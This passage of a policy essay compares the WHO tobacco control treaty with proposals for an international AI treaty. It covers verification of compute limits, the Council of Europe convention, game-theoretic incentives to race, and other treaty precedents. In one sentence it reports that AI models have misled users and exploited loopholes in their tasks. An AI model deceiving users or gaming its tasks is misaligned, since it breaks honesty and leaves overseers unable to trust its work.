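The last remedy is economic incentives. Parties could make access to their markets depend on meeting the treaty's standards for managing risk, or reserve some of the benefits of AI for states that comply. The nuclear non-proliferation regime works partly this way. As evidence that incentives help, Villalobos and Maas cite a 2022 study of many treaties led by Steven Hoffman, who also led the study that found no worldwide effect of the FCTC on smoking. The FCTC attracted 183 parties without offering them privileged access to markets.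 The difficulty has been getting them to carry it out, so an AI treaty would do better to tie its incentives to compliance than to membership.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a light convention with an objective, some principles, a conference of the parties (COP), and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. To get agreement quickly, it would leave most of the hard commitments and other institutions to protocols.

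They list nine possible protocols. Three would spread the benefits of AI: access to safe tools, the use of AI for global public goods, and a fair division of the income. Four would deal with public safety risks, concentrated power, mass manipulation and military use. The other two would set up ways for the world to make decisions about future AI and to discuss questions such as whether AI systems could be sentient.

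Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with the protocol on public safety, which sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No internationally coordinated restrictions; governments may still regulate on their own |
| Manageable | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model |
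| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safeguards bring the risk down |

States would have to enforce these rules on their own territory and let others check the relevant facilities. The paper suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory, and a body to settle disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it would eventually have to cover all states.

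Nothing in the FCTC is nearly as demanding as this protocol, but the tobacco history is still relevant because the plan depends on the protocol arriving with the convention or soon after it. The tobacco negotiators could also have drafted protocols alongside the convention but put them off, which did limited harm because so much of the substance was in the convention. If the protocol in the CIGI design were put off too, governments would have an objective, a set of principles and a regular meeting, but no limits on dangerous AI.

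The paper gives two examples of framework conventions, the UN treaties on climate change and on transnational organized crime. The organized crime treaty suits the plan better because the UN General Assembly adopted it in 2000 together with two of its protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also name areas of cooperation that could serve as partial models, including nuclear energy, climate, aviation and finance, but not tobacco.

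### The AI convention that already exists

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. It commits states to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to *Governance by Design (2026)*, the convention has a conference of the parties, reporting duties and rules on oversight, much like the FCTC.

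*What Does AI Success Look Like? (2026)* reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by March 2026, but that it had not yet entered into force. It needs only five ratifications to do so, compared with forty for the FCTC.

The larger problem is what the Council of Europe's convention leaves out. Villalobos and Maas list exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and work done before a system is deployed, and they consider most of the remaining duties redundant because other international rules already contain them. Each party decides how to apply the convention to private companies. A tobacco treaty on those terms would have let each government choose how to apply it to cigarette makers. The Council of Europe describes the convention as covering the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning. The exception for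 work before deployment matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a company may discover that a model is dangerous while still developing it.

The convention also contains little about the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions (2026)* found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it, and that none of the eight had taken on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

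The Council of Europe's AI convention is also unlikely to become global in its present form. Countries outside the Council can join, but a state that took no part in the negotiations needs the unanimous consent of the parties. Five Latin American countries helped draft the text, yet no country from the "Global Majority", roughly the world outside the rich West, had signed by July 2025, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Villalobos and Maas note that India refused to join the Council's cybercrime convention partly because India had not helped write it. The FCTC avoided this problem because WHO's members negotiated it together and any of them could join.

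### What governments asked for in 2026

Singapore made the most specific official proposal. On 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that the speech called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the UN agencies for telecommunications and atomic energy as examples. It is Garekar, not Balakrishnan, who compares the proposal with the climate convention.

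So far this is only an invitation to explore an idea, and it doesn't specify which duties the convention would include. Villalobos and Maas differ from Cass-Beggs and colleagues on that question. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, made a similar call for a common legal framework at the same session.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A "global framework" need not be a framework convention, or even a treaty. The tobacco process began with a similarly open request, and WHO's members took eight years to reach a treaty. Guterres is stepping down after ten years in the post (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future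 of AI*, 2026), so he will not be in office to see theework through. Brundtland's lobbying as head of WHO did much to start the tobacco negotiations, so the choice of Guterres's successor could matter a good deal.

### Why climate is the usual model

Garekar's comparison with climate agreements is the standard one. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)*, a review of treaty proposals, gives the climate convention as its well-known example of a framework convention. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, takes the 2015 climate agreement as the model for AI, and Tamminen (2026), in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*, also starts from climate change. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* responds to doubts that rival powers could agree on binding rules for AI by arguing that if they managed it for carbon emissions, they might manage it again.

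Climate is an attractive comparison because emissions harm people in other countries, as a dangerous AI system could, whereas most of the harm from smoking stays close to the smoker. But the climate treaties have a disappointing record. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* notes that global temperatures had passed the Paris limit of 1.5°C over the previous twelve months, and urges the organisers of AI summits to learn from the climate meetings' mistakes.

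Proposals for strict limits on AI tend to draw on arms control. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* refers to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements with each country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)* cites several arms treaties, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement. Proposals that draw on public health don't necessarily use tobacco as their model. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) name infectious diseases and nuclear weapons as global risks that the world has already learned to govern.

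The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) includes the FCTC but takes the wrong lesson from it. The report, from an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes a system for governing AI centred on the UN. Its table of lessons from other fields lists the FCTC under public health, beside WHO's International Health Regulations. The lesson it gives for AI is rapid response across borders, through reporting outbreaks, tracing their source, quarantine and sharing out resources, which are all measures from the health regulations. The FCTC deals with a slow epidemic that companies cause by selling a legal product, and it has no emergency procedures.

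The report later cites the FCTC in support of "ethical review", which the treaty does not provide for either. When it suggests using conventions to place binding duties on states, its footnote cites the climate convention as the example. The FCTC would have been the better choice, since it imposed concrete requirements on its parties from the start.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sensibly treats a precedent as evidence that states can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work. By that standard, the FCTC deserves more attention than it gets. The evidence about its effect on smoking is mixed, but the treaty shows that governments can agree on firm duties despite opposition from a rich industry and several major powers. The AI proposals make almost no use of this. They cite the FCTC for a point of drafting or include it in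 a list, and their arguments would be just as strong without it.

### The missing rule on companies

The proposals do not take up Article 5.3, the most distinctive provision an AI treaty could borrow, although several express concern about the power of AI companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a few people in a handful of companies are making choices for the whole world. They propose a more representative way of making those decisions, which would help, but companies could still lobby the representatives. None of the remedies in Villalobos and Maas addresses lobbying.

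The World Internet Conference's report comes closest to naming the problem when it warns that large technology companies may have too much influence on policy, which could end in "regulatory capture". It recommends that companies disclose more and submit to audits, but it also treats their broad participation in governance as necessary. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which all develop AI models, and of the equipment makers Lenovo and ZTE. Some of the firms an AI treaty would regulate have therefore already helped to shape a proposal for one. Under a strict copy of the tobacco guidelines, governments would have to refuse any draft rules that these companies had helped to write. Their involvement doesn't make the report's advice bad, and the programme behind it also drew on many universities and public institutes.

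Governments have moved a little way toward Article 5.3. In the week of Balakrishnan's speech, the EU and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for binding international oversight of frontier AI by governments in place of self-regulation by companies. The declaration covers who should make the rules, but not how to protect the rule-makers, which is the subject of Article 5.3. Balakrishnan mentioned the "huge financial incentives" of companies that already have frontier models, but as a reason why it is too late to call a halt.

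Campaigners in other fields have been quicker to borrow the rule. Corporate Accountability, a group that has long campaigned against the tobacco industry, writes that Article 5.3 is inspiring calls to get fossil fuel companies out of the UN climate talks, and that it could protect a pandemic treaty from drug companies. The climate convention admits business groups as observers and has no equivalent of Article 5.3. An AI treaty that copied it would start without such a rule.

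## Where does the comparison break down?

The most serious difference is probably in what a government gains by acting alone. Cutting smoking makes its citizens healthier whatever its neighbours do, but holding back its AI companies may only let a rival get ahead. An AI treaty would therefore need closer checks, and would be harder to make work without the great powers.

### Gains that depend on rivals

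Villalobos and Maas distinguish law-making treaties, which bind each party whatever the others do, from interdependent treaties, in which each party's performance depends on that of the others. They class framework conventions as law-making. The FCTC fits, since a party must put warnings on its cigarette packs even if others don't. A limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would be a reciprocal obligation, one that a state has reason to keep only if other states do. Lawyers might still classify the treaty as law-making, but that would give a government little reason to comply while a rival was violating it.

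A two-country example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a country that cuts smoking gains 5 from better health and loses 2 from lower revenue and political trouble. Its neighbour gains 1 because less advertising and fewer smuggled cigarettes cross the border.

For AI, suppose that each country either holds back its developers or lets them race, and that each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back. If either one races, the danger lowers each country's payoff by 1. A country that races alone also gains a lead worth 2, and the other country loses 2. In the last row of the table, only the loss from the danger changes, from 1 to 4.

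| Payoff to one country | Both act | It acts alone | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting smoking | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Holding back AI, small danger | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Holding back AI, large danger | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

A country is better off cutting smoking whatever its neighbours do. Governments still needed a treaty because much of the opposition came from cigarette companies and sympathetic ministries at home.

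When the danger from AI is small, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A treaty can change this by punishing cheats. A country gains 1 by cheating on a rival that is holding back, so a punishment that takes away 2 will deter it only if the chance of being caught is better than even.

The best reply is that the danger may be large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. If the danger is large, a country that cheats on a rival that is holding back gets 1 instead of 3. But if the rival is racing, holding back is still the worse choice. With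 these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it puts the chance that its rival is secretly racing below one half, so even governments that fear superintelligence would need to check on each other.

Some people in the industry seem to see the problem this way. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. But governments would have to make the treaty, and the superintelligence draft concedes that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

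### Checking that others comply

The FCTC gives parties almost no way to verify that others are complying. Parties only report on themselves, and 54 of the 183 did not do so in the latest round. This is tolerable because one country's failure to comply does little harm to the others and is hard to hide, since anyone can look at a cigarette packet or a billboard. A secret AI project would be much harder to see, and it might determine which country leads.

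The superintelligence draft shows how much more a limit on AI development would need than the tobacco convention provides. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose training used about four times as many operations as the ban allows.

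To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Governments would therefore look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access, because methods for checking chips remotely are immature.

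Counting chips would not be enough either. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip to give the same assurance, and governments would be monitoring ordinary computers. The draft would therefore also restrict research, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The limits on research look like the hardest part to verify, because a few people with a new idea leave far less evidence than a data centre does.

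An AI limit would also need a way to end, whereas tobacco controls do not, because nobody expects cigarettes to become safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer, while progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to establish. The paper recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse.

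Under the same paper's proposal, a party could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The FCTC requires a year's notice. The exit clause is meant to let parties respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. According to the paper, the great powers would be expected to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless parties can shut down each other's chips. That may not be enough, since only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted their latest climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

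Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that states will accept more than the tobacco convention requires. Governments agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an unprecedented degree of international control, because they believed the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Similar inspections are possible for AI, but governments would first have to fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war.

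### The countries it could not do without

The United States signed the FCTC in 2004 but never ratified it. This did not stop the treaty from working elsewhere, to the extent that it worked at all, because a smoking ban in Uruguay does not depend on one in Texas. The United States could also regulate tobacco products on its own, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to do so.

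Unlike the tobacco convention, a limit on frontier AI could not work if the United States or China stayed out, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. A treaty without the United States would leave out the leading companies. The superintelligence draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

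This also weakens one of the methods that made the FCTC strong. The treaty's supporters could outnumber reluctant states in the regional groups and go ahead without those that stayed out, but no majority can impose an AI limit on the United States or China. The draft therefore makes these two countries the first members of the council that would run the agreement. Other governments would have good reason to resent that, after years of complaints that rich countries make AI rules without them.

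Even if the United States joined an AI treaty, it might not stay in. It joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and withdrew again, and in 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia.

A treaty without the two powers could still influence how companies sell AI. The conditions on market access that Villalobos and Maas propose can also change behaviour outside the countries that set them. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the EU does it. For example, an American company might change a chatbot everywhere to keep its European customers. But market rules affect a model much less if a company trains it in the United States and keeps it for its own use.

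Smaller countries also have some power over the hardware. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on factories in Taiwan. In theory, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could withhold supplies from a country that refused to join the treaty. They seem very unlikely to do this to the United States, which both rely on for defence.

### A slow process and a fast technology

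The FCTC took eight years to get from the first request to an agreed text, and another 21 months to enter into force. AI can change a great deal in less than those 21 months. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index measures useful work, not danger, but a treaty drafted around the models of October 2025 would have been badly out of date 13 months later.

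Framework conventions can move quickly. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and its Montreal Protocol, which imposed the actual limits, in September 1987. Villalobos and Maas compare the time between the main environmental conventions and their later agreements, and the table adds the FCTC to their comparison.

| Convention | Later agreement | Time between entries into force |
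|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biodiversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Climate | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Tobacco | Illicit trade protocol | 13 years |
| Biodiversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

The ozone case is encouraging but unusual. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after governments adopted the convention, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were expected. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no substitute that would let them give it up cheaply. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, in which case the protocol will also be hard to negotiate.

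Even the ozone timetable may be too slow for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that ozone depletion was gradual and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. The Vienna Convention could therefore start with research and leave limits for later. For AI, the paper proposes setting limits from the first day and negotiating later over when to relax them. This is a sensible response to AI's pace, but it gives up the easy start that makes framework conventions attractive.

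### Measured harm and forecast harm

When countries negotiated the FCTC, researchers had already followed smokers for decades and counted the deaths, but the gravest AI risks are still forecasts. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their first major study linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, more than fifty years before the treaty. The superintelligence draft cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such surveys show that many experts are worried, but nobody can check their estimates against a record of past cases.

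There is direct evidence of AI failures short of catastrophe. Models have misled their users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, and one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. This evidence is reason enough to take the subject seriously, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

Waiting for evidence as strong as the evidence of tobacco's harms would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. Governments could act late on smoking and still save lives, but according to the draft, a dangerous enough AI system might leave no chance to recover. States have acted on forecasts before. They agreed to limit nuclear weapons before any nuclear war between great powers, although they had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

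AI campaigners also have an advantage that tobacco campaigners lacked. Cigarette companies spent decades denying that their product was deadly, whereas some heads of AI companies have themselves warned of AI's dangers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%.

Some harms from AI resemble tobacco's. A chatbot may encourage an unhealthy dependence or respond badly to someone who is suicidal, and companies may market such products to children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Researchers can study these harms with health records and trials, much as they studied smoking. As with tobacco control, a country that restricts marketing to minors, requires warnings or makes companies liable protects its own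 people whatever other countries do, so self-reporting might be good enough. The FCTC is a much better model for a treaty on these harms than for a limit on superintelligence.

### Attempts to copy it elsewhere

Public health groups have called for a framework convention on alcohol for about two decades, but WHO's members have agreed only on a non-binding strategy, in 2010, and an action plan, in 2022. Yet alcohol seems the easiest subject for a second FCTC, because it harms the people who consume it, the evidence is long-standing, and a country that reduces drinking benefits whatever its neighbours do. Good evidence and a benefit from acting alone are evidently not enough to produce a treaty. Most governments do not want to eliminate drinking, and the same is true of AI.

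Countries began negotiating a plastics treaty in 2022 and meant to finish in two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). They still have no text. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, according to the Associated Press story *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, published by KSL. In late 2026 the chair circulated a paper with optional wording that would exclude production from the treaty. Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

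The dispute over limiting production is a bad sign for an AI treaty, because a cap on frontier AI development would also limit production, and the producing countries would again have the most to lose. The FCTC avoided this dispute because it works mainly by reducing demand and sets no ceiling on how many cigarettes a country may make.

Some people involved in the tobacco treaty have tried to bring its rule on industry interference into the plastics treaty talks. In Eco-Business' *Building integrity into the plastics treaty*, Vera da Costa e Silva, a former head of the FCTC's secretariat, and Deborah Sy call for safeguards against conflicts of interest. They would exclude tobacco companies, which make plastic cigarette filters, but accept that other businesses may have a legitimate role in research and product design. If even they would not apply the full tobacco rule to the plastics industry,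 applying it to all AI companies would be hard to justify.

The Pandemic Agreement is the treaty most like the FCTC, and only the second that WHO's members have negotiated under the same article of WHO's constitution (PAHO, 2025). They adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). States cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them, and it will still need 60 ratifications after that before it can enter into force (UN Geneva, 2025).

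The annex was due at the Assembly of May 2026. Negotiators still had no consensus when they met again that November, in a session whose opening Cullinan describes in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). They have now promised to finish by the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

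NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that countries could adopt the agreement only because they postponed the most contentious details. Framework conventions usually do this, but here, unlike with the FCTC, the rest of the treaty has to wait until those details are settled.

The annex is also hard to agree on because its duties are reciprocal. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a dangerous virus, they will get the vaccines that companies develop from it. Richer countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they do not want researchers to have to sign a contract before using the data. An AI treaty that offered countries a share of the benefits in return for restraint could face the same dispute over who must deliver first.

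The United States has left WHO and is not taking part in the talks. It is making its own deals with individual countries, and some of these deals exchange pathogen data for health aid. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, told NPR that the deals could undermine the shared system before it exists.
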